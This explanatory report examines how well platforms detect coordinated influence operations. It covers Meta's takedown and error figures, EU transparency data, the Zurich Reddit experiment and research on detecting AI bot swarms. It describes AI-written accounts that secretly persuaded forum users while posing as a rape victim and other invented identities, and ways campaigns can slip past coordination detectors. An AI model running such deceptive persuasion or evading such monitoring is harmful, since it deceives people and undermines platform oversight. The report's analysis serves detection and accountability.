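The change may also make Doppelganger harder to find. In Stoto's simulations, software caught a fast outbreak far more often than a slow one. Thousands of similar ads are like the fast outbreak, while several campaigns of about 20 accounts and Pages are like the slow one. If Meta detects less Doppelganger activity next year, readers can't tell from a count of removals whether the operators are doing less or hiding better.

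### How two networks found an audience

Meta's summaries usually give the number of accounts in a network, its followers and what it spent on ads. These are the figures for four networks in the August report:

| Origin and main target | Facebook accounts | Pages | Instagram accounts | Followers of Pages | Followers on Instagram | Ad spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Spain, targeting France and seven African countries | 8 | 24 | 6 | 184,200 | 5,400 | $21,400 |
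| Israel, targeting eight countries | 215 | 4 | 1,044 | 32,500 | 248,000 | $100 |
| Russia, targeting Hungary | 6 | 4 | 0 | 15,200 | None | $1,400 |
| Iran, targeting the United States | 4 | 0 | 31 | None | 79,400 | Not given |

The network in France and Spain paid for patriotic ads to attract followers, then showed them posts against Ukraine or in favor of military cooperation between Moscow and the Sahel. If the ads brought in every follower of its Pages, each follower cost about 12 cents. The operators ran the Pages from fake profiles, some apparently bought from account farms.

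The Israeli network spent almost nothing on ads and relied on its automated commenters, a method its operators called "Mother-Child". Meta judges that the network worked for several clients. It created brands to attack candidates before France's 2026 municipal elections, criticized the governments of Angola and Iran, and aimed a few of its automated accounts at New York's mayoral race.

These figures measure the size of an operation better than its influence. Some followers may be fake, and one person may follow several accounts, so the sum of the two follower columns is not the size of the audience. Ad spending leaves out wages, software and the price of bought accounts. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that the Iranian network's engagement was "meaningful but limited". Its operators had asked politicians and news outlets to collaborate on posts, but none of those attempts succeeded.

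Meta identified generative AI use in all twelve networks, whereas a year earlier it had mostly seen it in the best-funded operations. The newest use is video, which operators of very different skill levels now produce. Forensic analysis could still identify most of the AI-made video that Meta reviewed.

### The networks Meta did not catch

Meta maintains that looking for suspicious behavior still works when networks use AI, but its evidence comes only from the networks it removed. A network that its signals can't detect would never appear in the report. Meta caught twelve networks, and it would have published the same twelve case summaries whether it had missed three others, for a sensitivity of 80%, or 108, for a sensitivity of 10%.

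Health departments find the outbreaks they missed by checking other sources, as New York did with the 49 that its emergency-room system missed. The closest equivalent in Meta's report is the help it received from outsiders. Meta found the Burke Institute network only after OpenAI shared information, so its own signals had either missed the network or not yet led to action. GLOBSEC's exposure of the fake polling institute in Moldova is a similar case. But outsiders find only some of what Meta misses, so these cases aren't enough to calculate a miss rate.

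The reports rarely show how long a network ran before Meta caught it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), for example, describes an Iranian operation that began targeting English speakers in the summer of 2025. Meta removed it in the last quarter of that year, before it had built a real audience. Based on those dates, the delay could have been anything from a few days to six months. If every case summary gave the dates of the first post and the first lead, readers could calculate timeliness as they do for an outbreak.

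Meta's cumulative totals have the same limitation. Since it began reporting, Meta has traced 53 networks to Russia, 41 to Iran and 14 to China. Investigators find more networks where they look harder, though those countries may well run the most operations. In a chapter on hackers' misuse of its AI models, Meta cautions that "what we observe is shaped by where and how we look", which also applies to influence operations.

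Meta could measure sensitivity directly by having a separate team run harmless test networks without telling the investigators, then publishing how many the investigators found and how quickly. The test would show only how well Meta finds the kinds of networks the team thought to build, a limitation shared by tests that use invented outbreaks in hospital data, but it would still be better evidence than a list of successes. Meta would also have to repeat the test, since it expects the defenders' present advantage over AI to last for a limited time.

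### Real communities inside fake networks

Removing a whole network can harm people who had no part in it. Operators post in Groups that real people set up, take over the management of real Pages, and hire people who don't know whom they are working for. In 2025 Meta described Russian operators who had used unwitting freelance social media managers in Africa.

That December, Meta revised its rules on inauthentic behavior to simplify them and to help such communities stay online. According to Meta's summary of the change, authentic communities, Pages and Groups may remain even if an operation targeted, managed or co-opted them, as long as they were not involved in it.

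Some cases are easy to decide. An Iranian network aimed at Nigeria and South Africa posted in local activists' Facebook Groups, which did nothing wrong by having an impostor among their members. Meta removed the French and Spanish Pages because the operators controlled them, even though the Pages had real followers. The decision is harder when a real community started a Page and an operator later managed it. If Meta leaves the Page up, the operator may try to regain an audience that already trusts it, but if Meta removes it, the members lose their community because of someone else's deception.

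The rule should improve specificity because it gives investigators a reason to separate a community from the people manipulating it. The size of the improvement is unknown because the August 2026 report does not include the number of communities Meta spared or the number it removed in earlier takedowns.

### The same mistakes as two percentages

Meta began publishing a global error rate for its removals in 2025. In the third quarter of that year, its enforcement precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. At the end of the first half of 2026, it averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

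The company also reports these mistakes in a way that makes them look much smaller. In the third quarter of 2025, people posted hundreds of billions of items on the two platforms, and Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of them. Both statements can be true. Suppose people post a million items, and Meta removes 5,000 of them, 500 by mistake:

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes as a share of all posts | 500 / 1,000,000 | 0.05% |
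| Mistakes as a share of removals | 500 / 5,000 | 10% |

The first figure is the chance that Meta removes a random post by mistake. Since most posts are harmless, it is close to 100% minus the specificity. The second, the relevant one for someone whose post was removed, is the chance that a given removal was wrong, or 100% minus the precision.

Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongly flagged items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, or more than half a million mistakes a day across the two platforms.

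To estimate precision, Meta samples the items it removed, and reviewers label each one as a violation or not. Two people may review an item, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains this and gives an example in which 98% precision means that 9,800 of every 10,000 items were "incorrectly identified as violating", evidently a mistake for "correctly".

The method tests whether removals follow Meta's rules, so removals under an overly broad rule can still count as correct. Changes in how reviewers label samples can also move the figures. Meta gave this as the main reason its estimates of nudity, violent content and bullying rose in the third quarter of 2025. Such changes could also explain part of Instagram's rise from 87% to 92%.

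Precision also improves if a company removes only the most obvious violations. In January 2025 Meta began loosening its moderation to allow more speech, and by the second quarter it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Some of that reduction could come from more careful decisions and some from fewer removals, but the percentage alone doesn't show how much came from each.

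An average error rate can hide periods when errors are much more common. In the last quarter of 2025, a software bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company called "a very brief period". At the children's hospital that Wieland and colleagues studied, average specificity hid a surge of false alarms each winter.

### No error rate for influence operations or fake accounts

None of these figures covers CIB specifically. The precision estimate is for removed content across most of Meta's enforcement actions. Reviewing individual posts would also be a poor way to test a CIB takedown. A post by "Ani", the probably invented young woman from the Armenian network, might break no rule. Meta removed the account because of who it believed was running it, which a reviewer can't judge from a post.

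Meta also doesn't publish an error rate for fake accounts in general. The fake-accounts page of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives three measures: how common fake accounts are, how many the company acted on, and the "proactive rate", which is the share of those accounts that Meta found before users reported them. Unlike sensitivity, this rate leaves out the fake accounts that Meta missed. A company that found 99 fake accounts itself, learned of one more from a user and missed 900 would have a proactive rate of 99% and a sensitivity of 10%.

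Meta (2026) took action against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It estimated that fake accounts were about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth. The advertising trade body VAB added up Meta's figures for 2025 and got 3.5 billion fake accounts, according to PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds*.

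Most of these accounts have nothing to do with politics. Many belong to spammers seeking money, and the category includes personal profiles that people set up for a business or a pet. Meta's software often detects fake accounts within minutes of their creation, so a spammer who keeps making new ones can add thousands to the total. The total excludes the millions of attempts to create accounts that Meta blocks every day.

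A rise in attempts to create accounts explains the increase from 692 million to 1.1 billion better than improved detection alone, because the share of fake accounts among daily users rose too. Better detection alone should have lowered that share. However, Meta rounds its estimates to whole percentages, so the rise from 4% to 5% may reflect only a small change.

The twelve CIB networks in the August report contained 470 Facebook accounts. In late 2025, Facebook was removing that many fake accounts about every three and a half seconds. Even if all 470 had belonged to genuine people, an error rate for all fake-account removals would hardly change, so an error rate for influence operations would need its own sample.

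### What appeals reveal

Appeals give some evidence about wrongful account removals. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook terminated 106.3 million accounts in the European Union in the first half of 2025 for reasons of "account integrity", the report's closest category to fake accounts. Software made 97% of those decisions. Owners appealed 2.84 million times, and Facebook restored 556,764 accounts.

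Facebook reversed about 20% of the appealed terminations, but only 0.5% of all terminations. The first figure overstates the error rate because people with genuine accounts are more likely to appeal. The second probably understates it because some genuine owners give up or never try. It could also be too high, since Facebook may have restored some fake accounts and some appeals concerned terminations from before January. Even so, Facebook restored more than half a million accounts in six months, which is a large number.

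Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For Facebook posts, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with 10.7% in English, 18.5% in German and 23.1% in Italian.

All of these language figures are higher than the overall rate, probably because the overall rate also includes account terminations, which outnumber removed posts by more than four to one and which Meta seldom reverses. The tens of millions of accounts removed without dispute would then hide the much higher error rate for posts. Meta cautions that the overturn rate is only a rough measure of accuracy, because some reversals aren't errors and some errors are never reversed.

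Independent reviewers reach harsher conclusions about the cases they see. Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews users' disputes with platforms, ruled against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube in more than three-quarters of its decisions between November 2024 and August 2025, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. People bring the disputes they expect to win, and the Centre also ruled for the user when a platform didn't supply the content, so this share can't be used to estimate how often ordinary removals are wrong. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions, has agreed to examine for the first time how Meta disables accounts, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026).

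### Error rates under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. They have had to use a common template since July 2025, and the first reports to use it cover the second half of that year. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures reported by eight social media platforms. These figures cover all kinds of moderation, so they don't provide error rates for influence operations specifically.

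The template asks for accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, and recall is another name for sensitivity. Together the three figures also reveal something the companies did not report. Suppose a share p of the items that a company examined broke its rules. Its software missed p × (1 − recall) of the items and wrongly flagged p × recall × (1 − precision) / precision. Those two groups make up all the errors, so

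p = (1 − accuracy) / ((1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision).

The last column of this table applies the formula, on the assumption that each company calculated its three figures from the same set of items:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of examined items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
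| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | No possible value |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | About 75% |
| YouTube, users' posts | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | About 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | About 59% |

Recall, the share of violations caught, appears to be 94% for TikTok and only 52% for Facebook, but the two figures are hard to compare. TikTok's figures are consistent with a sample in which almost every item broke the rules, such as videos that its software or users had already flagged, while Facebook's are consistent with one in which violations were rare, as they are on the platform as a whole. Finding nearly all the violations is much easier among suspicious videos than among everything people post. Facebook's recall is the lowest in the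 table apart from YouTube's figure for users' posts, perhaps because Facebook used a harder test.

Accuracy is almost meaningless when violations are rare. Facebook's software missed nearly half of the violations, but its accuracy still rounded to 1.00. YouTube's figures for users' posts imply that its software caught only 15 of every 10,000 violations, yet its accuracy was 98.9%, the same as if it had never flagged anything. Catching so few suggests that YouTube counted something different from the other companies or made a mistake.

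Snapchat's figures can't all come from the same set of items. With a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.95, accuracy would have to be at least 0.89, but Snapchat reported 0.84.

The companies also broke down the figures differently. The template requires results for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 and X covered seven, but Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Results by language matter for elections in smaller countries, where software may have learned from fewer examples in the local language. Meta's overturn rates show how far accuracy can vary between languages.

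TikTok's reinstatement figures cast some doubt on its reported precision. The company reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions were correct, according to Social Media Today, which implies an error rate of 2.4%. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and later reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The two figures cover different places and periods, and the second includes removals by people. But reinstatements usually miss some errors, so we would expect the reinstatement rate to be lower than the true error rate, and it is twice the reported one. The true error rate matters more as human review shrinks. Software alone made 94.1% of TikTok's removals in the EU in the first half of 2026, and its moderation staff there had fallen from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738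 (Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*).

The EU has a second record that could serve as a check, a public database to which platforms must send a statement of reasons for each moderation decision. The eight platforms sent 630 million statements in the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the companies' reports and found large conflicts. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against users' posts on its own initiative under its own rules, but the database held about 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked almost none of its decisions as automated, which the researchers considered implausible because it made nearly all of them on the day the content appeared.

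The database can reveal these contradictions but not whether a removal was right, because each entry describes the decision without identifying the post or account. This protects users' privacy but prevents outsiders from reviewing a sample. To estimate precision independently, vetted researchers would need platforms to show them a random sample of removed accounts and the evidence against them.

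## The Reddit experiment and methods for detecting coordinated AI accounts

Measuring how many influence operations a platform misses requires knowing about an operation it didn't find. One such case comes from Reddit, where University of Zurich researchers secretly ran 34 accounts from November 2024 to March 2025 and had AI models write the comments. They later handed over a list of the accounts, so outsiders can compare it with what Reddit and its users noticed.

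### Four months on a debating forum

The researchers chose r/changemyview, a forum of almost four million users. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how software assigned each new post at random to one of three groups:

- In the generic group, the models saw only the post.
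- In the personalized group, another model first read the poster's history and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The models then wrote replies with these guesses in hand.
- In the community-aligned group, the replies came from a model that the team had trained on past comments that won deltas.

For each post, the software produced 16 replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted it. According to the draft, a researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

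The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, of which 478 remained after the team dropped those that people later deleted. Replies won deltas 18% of the time in the personalized group, 17% in the generic group and 9% in the community-aligned group, compared with 3% for ordinary replies. These rates are uncertain because the team dropped more than half of the posts. Alpert and Adams (2025) add in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* that the study had no controls for bots or trolls, so some of the people the AI persuaded may have been AI.

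Sources give different numbers of comments. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzes the archive that Reddit let the moderators release, which contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. Some comments may have disappeared before the release. In 43% of the archived comments, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own.

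### Who found the accounts

The researchers revealed the accounts themselves. They wrote to the forum's moderators on March 17, 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told members on April 26. The draft reports that users "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments, but the forum's rules may have discouraged such complaints. In their announcement, *META*, CMV Mod Team (2025) assured members that Rule 3 did not stop them from discussing the fake accounts in that thread, which suggests that members felt less free to do so in ordinary threads.

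Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said that neither the moderators nor the company had known about the experiment, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Yet Reddit had removed some of the accounts for breaking its rules. The researchers gave the moderators a list of those accounts and another of the accounts that were still active. When the moderators made their announcement, 13 of the 34 accounts were active and 21 were gone.

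If Reddit removed all 21 accounts before the researchers came forward, its sensitivity was 62% for individual accounts and zero for the operation, because its staff or software would have caught most of the accounts without recognizing that they belonged together. Alpert and Adams caution that the order of events is unclear, and if some removals came later, 62% is too high.

### The ethical dispute

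The researchers acknowledged that they had broken the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologized. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible. They also falsely told one of their models that the users had given informed consent.

The moderators objected most to the deception. Accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The university's ethics commission had authorized arguments based on values, and according to the moderators, the researchers switched to personalized arguments without consulting the commission again. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had tested AI persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, which didn't require deceiving anyone.

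The commission had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. It later gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The university at first defended publication, saying the project gave important insights and the risks were minimal. After Reddit announced legal demands, the university told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish.

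Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who asked whether people would still trust that they weren't debating bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Such a loss of trust doesn't require any single comment to be dangerous, so reviewing the comments one by one could not have prevented it. It also limits how a platform could test its own investigators, because otherwise harmless test accounts do harm when they deceive people who haven't agreed to take part.

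### What a single miss can show

The experiment shows that an operation of 34 AI-run accounts can last for four months on a large, actively moderated forum without anyone publicly identifying it. The experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones write better.

The case can't show how often Reddit misses operations. A company that caught 95% of them would still miss one in 20, and this could have been one of those misses. The case also can't be used to estimate specificity, because nobody outside Reddit knows how many genuine accounts the company removed in the same months.

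The forum was also an unusually easy place for AI to fit in, because members invite strangers to send them long, well-organized counterarguments. The median AI comment was 226 words. More importantly, the accounts argued against whatever each poster believed instead of pushing a common message, and the archive's 1,532 comments are spread over 1,515 threads. An ordinary influence operation has to repeat its point, which gives investigators something to look for.

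### How researchers look for coordination

Operations often mix automated accounts with accounts that people run, so researchers have increasingly stopped asking whether one account is a bot and started asking whether several accounts act together. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, follow a framework that Pacheco and colleagues proposed in 2021. The usual method has four steps:

1. Choose a trace, such as the links an account shares, the times it posts or the text it writes.
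2. Compare every account with every other and calculate how similar their traces are.
3. Keep only the links between accounts whose similarity would be very unlikely by chance.
4. Look for clusters in the resulting network, and have a person inspect them.

The second step has to allow for how much each account posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis first simply counted matching posts, and large news channels came out as the most suspicious because they all covered the same events. They then divided by volume:

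similarity = matching posts / √(posts by the first account × posts by the second)

Suppose two news channels publish 2,500 posts each and have 50 matching posts. Their similarity is 50/2,500, or 0.02. Two campaign channels with 200 posts each and 40 matches have a similarity of 40/200, or 0.2. The campaign channels have fewer matches, but those matches make up ten times as large a share of their output.

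The third step needs a baseline, and a poor one makes ordinary behavior look improbable. Two weeks contain 10,080 two-minute intervals. If two accounts each post in 200 of them, at random times, they should coincide about 200 × 200 / 10,080 times, or four. But if both post only during the same eight hours of the day, they share 3,360 intervals and should coincide about 12 times. An analyst who ignored daily schedules would therefore find three times the expected number of coincidences between two strangers in the same time zone.

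### Fifty false links

Comparing every account with every other means running an enormous number of tests, which was also the problem for health departments that check hundreds of counts a day. Among n accounts there are n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs. If two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of matching, the number of false links grows like this:

| Accounts | Pairs | Expected false links |
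|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 4,999,950,000 | 5,000 |

Ten times as many accounts produce a hundred times as many false links, so a threshold that worked in a small study will fail on a whole platform.

Fifty false links matter less when the operation is larger. A network of 38 accounts, like the one Meta removed in Armenia, has 703 pairs. If the method finds half of those pairs in a search of 10,000 accounts, about 88% of the links it reports will be correct. A network of ten accounts has only 45 pairs, so if the method finds half of them, only about 31% of the reported links will be correct.

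Clusters of linked accounts are much better evidence of coordination than single links. Fifty chance links among 10,000 accounts will mostly form isolated pairs. The odds that even one group of three accounts will all be linked to one another by chance are about one in six million. Investigators therefore examine clusters and largely ignore pairs.

That calculation assumes that unrelated accounts match independently, which is often untrue. If 300 volunteers shared a petition at noon because a charity asked them to, they would form 44,850 linked pairs, more than 60 times as many as the Armenian network could. Fans who share a new song in the minute of its release would also appear linked. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) attributes such alignment in viral trends, memes and hashtags mostly to shared emotion or identity rather than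 deliberate strategy. Speed alone is also weak evidence of coordination. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that one in ten forwarded messages on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers, went out within about two minutes of the original.

The method therefore measures whether accounts behave alike but doesn't show who runs them. Whoever inspects a cluster has to find separate evidence, such as invented names or one operator running many profiles.

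### Learning from past takedowns

To measure a detector's errors, researchers need accounts whose status they already know. They usually take these from platforms' takedowns and suspensions, which Antonakaki and Ioannidis describe as incomplete and biased toward what platforms already detect.

Suppose 100 operations are running, of which 60 repeat the same text and 40 don't. The platform catches 54 of the first kind and 2 of the second. Researchers then train a detector on those 56 cases, and it learns to find 90% of operations that repeat text and 5% of the others. Its sensitivity would be about 87% when tested on the takedowns, but 56% across all 100 operations. The researchers would not see the lower figure because the operations the platform missed are not in their data.

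A platform can also wrongly remove a group of real activists, and researchers who treat its takedowns as correct will then train their software to flag similar people.

### Bot detectors and the people they mislabeled

The older approach was to judge each account separately. Widely used tools such as Botometer learned from labeled examples of bots and people, then scored new accounts on features such as posting frequency and follower counts. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers who compared several such tools found that they often disagreed about the same accounts. Each disagreement means that at least one tool mislabeled a person as a bot or a bot as a person.

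La Gatta and colleagues also tested detectors on new data. Their data came from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 225 recruited participants, of whom 86 were active, and 80 bots. The bots had learned to spread a message by trial and error, a technique called reinforcement learning, so the test is not specifically about accounts that run on language models. The detectors had learned from older collections of Twitter accounts, and three of them show how they did:

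| Method | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| BotBuster, trained on data from 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| RFS, trained on data from 2020 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| RFS, trained on data from 2011 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Participants' pooled reports | 0.67 | 0.51 |

The detector with perfect sensitivity labeled every account a bot, so its precision of 0.51 means that about half of the accounts tested were bots, compared with 26% of the accounts on the network. Given that share, BotBuster's scores imply that it flagged nearly half of the real people. If 5% of accounts were bots, only about 6% of the accounts BotBuster flagged would be bots, hardly better than choosing accounts at random.

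The participants did better on precision because they reported few accounts. They never reported 228 of the 305 accounts, including 38 bots. An account reported once had a 47% chance of being a bot, and one reported four times had an 86% chance, though only seven accounts had exactly four reports. The pooled score gives more weight to people who had been accurate, which a platform could do only if it regularly checked their reports. Participants didn't improve over the five days. Native English speakers did far better than others, which matters for elections in countries where a platform has few reviewers who speak the language.

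Detection has largely moved from scoring single accounts to other approaches, including searching for coordination between accounts and combining human reports with software. La Gatta and colleagues found that people and software together outperformed either alone, since they tended to catch different bots. But for this comparison they retrained the software on data from the same experiment, and a platform wouldn't have such data when a new campaign begins.

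The third approach is software designed to detect language-model accounts. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines an account's profile, the order in which it posts, reposts and replies, and the output of two tools that estimate whether AI wrote its text. It was 98.46% accurate on Fox8-23, a dataset that contains language-model accounts found on Twitter, and 97.50% accurate on BotSim-24, which comes from a simulation.

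These scores are probably too optimistic for real use. The bots in Fox8-23 are from 2023, but its human accounts come from collections dated 2017 to 2019, so the detector may have partly learned to tell old data from new. Precision also falls when bots are rare. If the detector's sensitivity and specificity are both 98.46%, about 77% of the accounts it flags will be bots when bots make up 5% of all accounts, but only about 0.6% will be when bots make up one in 10,000.

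Language models may also help defenders. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) reports early evidence that they raise detectors' sensitivity by 6 to 10 percentage points. Detectors would then catch more bots, but their precision would barely improve where bots are rare.

### What counts as an AI swarm

The Zurich accounts were AI accounts under common control, but they weren't what researchers now call a swarm. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article in *Science*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

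- They keep lasting identities and memory.
- They work toward shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to how people respond.
- They need little human oversight.
- They can operate across several platforms.

In the Zurich experiment, a person reviewed every comment, the accounts did not argue for a common cause, and the process described in the draft kept no memory from one comment to the next.

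Schroeder and colleagues present much of the danger as a projection. They think that swarms could weaken current detection methods, which depend on accounts being suspiciously similar, and they say it is hard to separate malicious coordination from real grassroots movements, which also come in bursts. They still recommend that platforms monitor continuously for unusual coordination, with public audits, because this avoids judging whether posts are true. They also want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to provide a way to correct mistakes. Real users may be mistaken for bots, and people may falsely call their opponents bots to discredit them.

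### A test with hidden campaigns

Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested coordination detectors the way epidemiologists test outbreak software, by adding invented cases to real data. They collected 1.07 million messages, mostly in English and Russian, from 195 public Telegram channels between March and August 2025, and added groups of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each invented channel, plus either one or four posts that promoted a fictional claim. None of these posts appeared on Telegram, so no users were deceived.

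Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random campaign channel above a random genuine one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector compares | Score when the trace is present | Score when it is weak or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| The same link within an hour | 1.00 | No useful information |
| Posting in the same two-minute intervals | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
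| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 | 0.63–0.81 |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94 |

The last detector converts each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists even if one is in English and the other in Russian. It was the only detector that found every campaign with four promotional posts a day. Its weaker scores come from campaigns with one promotional post a day, which are comparable to slow disease outbreaks.

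The detector had poor precision despite scoring 0.94. On average, only one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious in that test belonged to the campaign. In the test where it scored 0.87, the average was 0.3, below the 0.5 expected from drawing ten channels at random. The campaign channels ranked above most genuine channels, but below the genuine channels that most resembled one another.

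Antonakaki and Ioannidis also measured how many genuine channels the detector flagged when its alarm threshold was set to catch 80% of campaign channels. For campaigns with four promotional posts a day, it flagged at most 0.3% of genuine channels. For the campaign that was hardest to detect, it flagged 16.6%, or about 32 of 195. If there were ten campaign channels and the detector caught eight, only about 20% of the channels it flagged would belong to the campaign. On a platform where one channel in 10,000 belonged to a campaign, that share would be about 3% even if the detector flagged only 0.3% of genuine channels.

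The detectors' mistakes were also uneven across groups of channels. For the hardest campaign, the meaning detector wrongly flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels, 29% of channels that collect open-source intelligence and 27% of channels aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. The wording detector, tested during the war between Iran and Israel in June 2025, wrongly flagged five of only eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. The two detectors disadvantaged different sides, which a single average error rate would have hidden. Some channels were probably flagged because they relay the same news agencies or repeat one another, which makes them resemble a campaign.

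These campaigns followed fixed schedules and did not respond to readers, so the results don't show how detectors would perform against a full swarm. Schroeder and colleagues suggest studying swarms in simulated social networks because defenders can't observe an attacker's agents directly. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried a version of this in which AI models played 100 genuine channels as well as the campaign. Every detector failed, including the meaning detector, which scored between 0.57 and 0.61 and flagged 62 to 72 of 120 genuine channels at 80% sensitivity.

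The main cause was the simulated background, where channels that all ran on the same model wrote such similar posts that their typical similarity score was about 40 times that of real channels. A simulation can therefore make a good detector look useless. The result also suggests a future problem for real platforms, whose baseline will shift if more genuine users have AI write their posts. Some simulated channels also repeated the campaign's claims in their own posts, and the detector flagged several of them. A real platform would face the same difficulty with people an operation has persuaded. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that telling them apart from the operators will take other evidence, such as an account's history and who influenced whom.

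## Two operations of 2026 reported by OpenAI and by platforms

Companies that make AI models hold evidence that social media platforms lack, because they can read what an operator asked a model to write. In 2026 OpenAI used such records to expose a fake research institute that people in Russia were promoting and a group of accounts, probably run from China, that criticized American data centers. Meta and X then reported on accounts connected with these operations. Neither operation seems to have persuaded many people, but some politicians and journalists exaggerated the data-center operation, which risked discrediting real Americans who opposed data centers.

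### A think tank with borrowed experts

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), investigators traced some AI-generated social media posts to the International Burke Institute, which called itself an "expert community" and gave an address in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. It also published a "sovereignty index" that supposedly measured how independent each country really was, and that favored Russia over Western countries.

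They checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on migration, written by three researchers at the Migration Policy Institute, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. Another called Germany's former "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", so the text was probably machine-translated from a Slavic language.

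Reporters and scholars found more problems without relying on OpenAI's records. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that one author on the list learned of it only when a Fortune reporter called, and that two other listed experts had died before the institute existed. The site also named at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organization. Jessica Brandt wrote in the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that none of them had heard of it. UNICEF, which the site named as a partner, denied any partnership.

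OpenAI and Meta saw different parts of the operation:

| | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence it held | Prompts in Russian, and the text and images ChatGPT produced | Accounts, Pages, ads and payments on Facebook and Instagram |
| What it found | Requests for comments, mostly in English, with no trace of a Russian author; logos for a dozen Telegram channels; requests for Russian summaries of those channels | 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts; invented analysts and journalists with matching AI-made photos and videos |
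| Main audience | Readers of English, with some posts in German | Western audiences, especially in France |
| Size of audience | Few views on most posts; about 10,000 to 20,000 followers for most Telegram channels | About 200 followers of the Pages and about 200 on Instagram |

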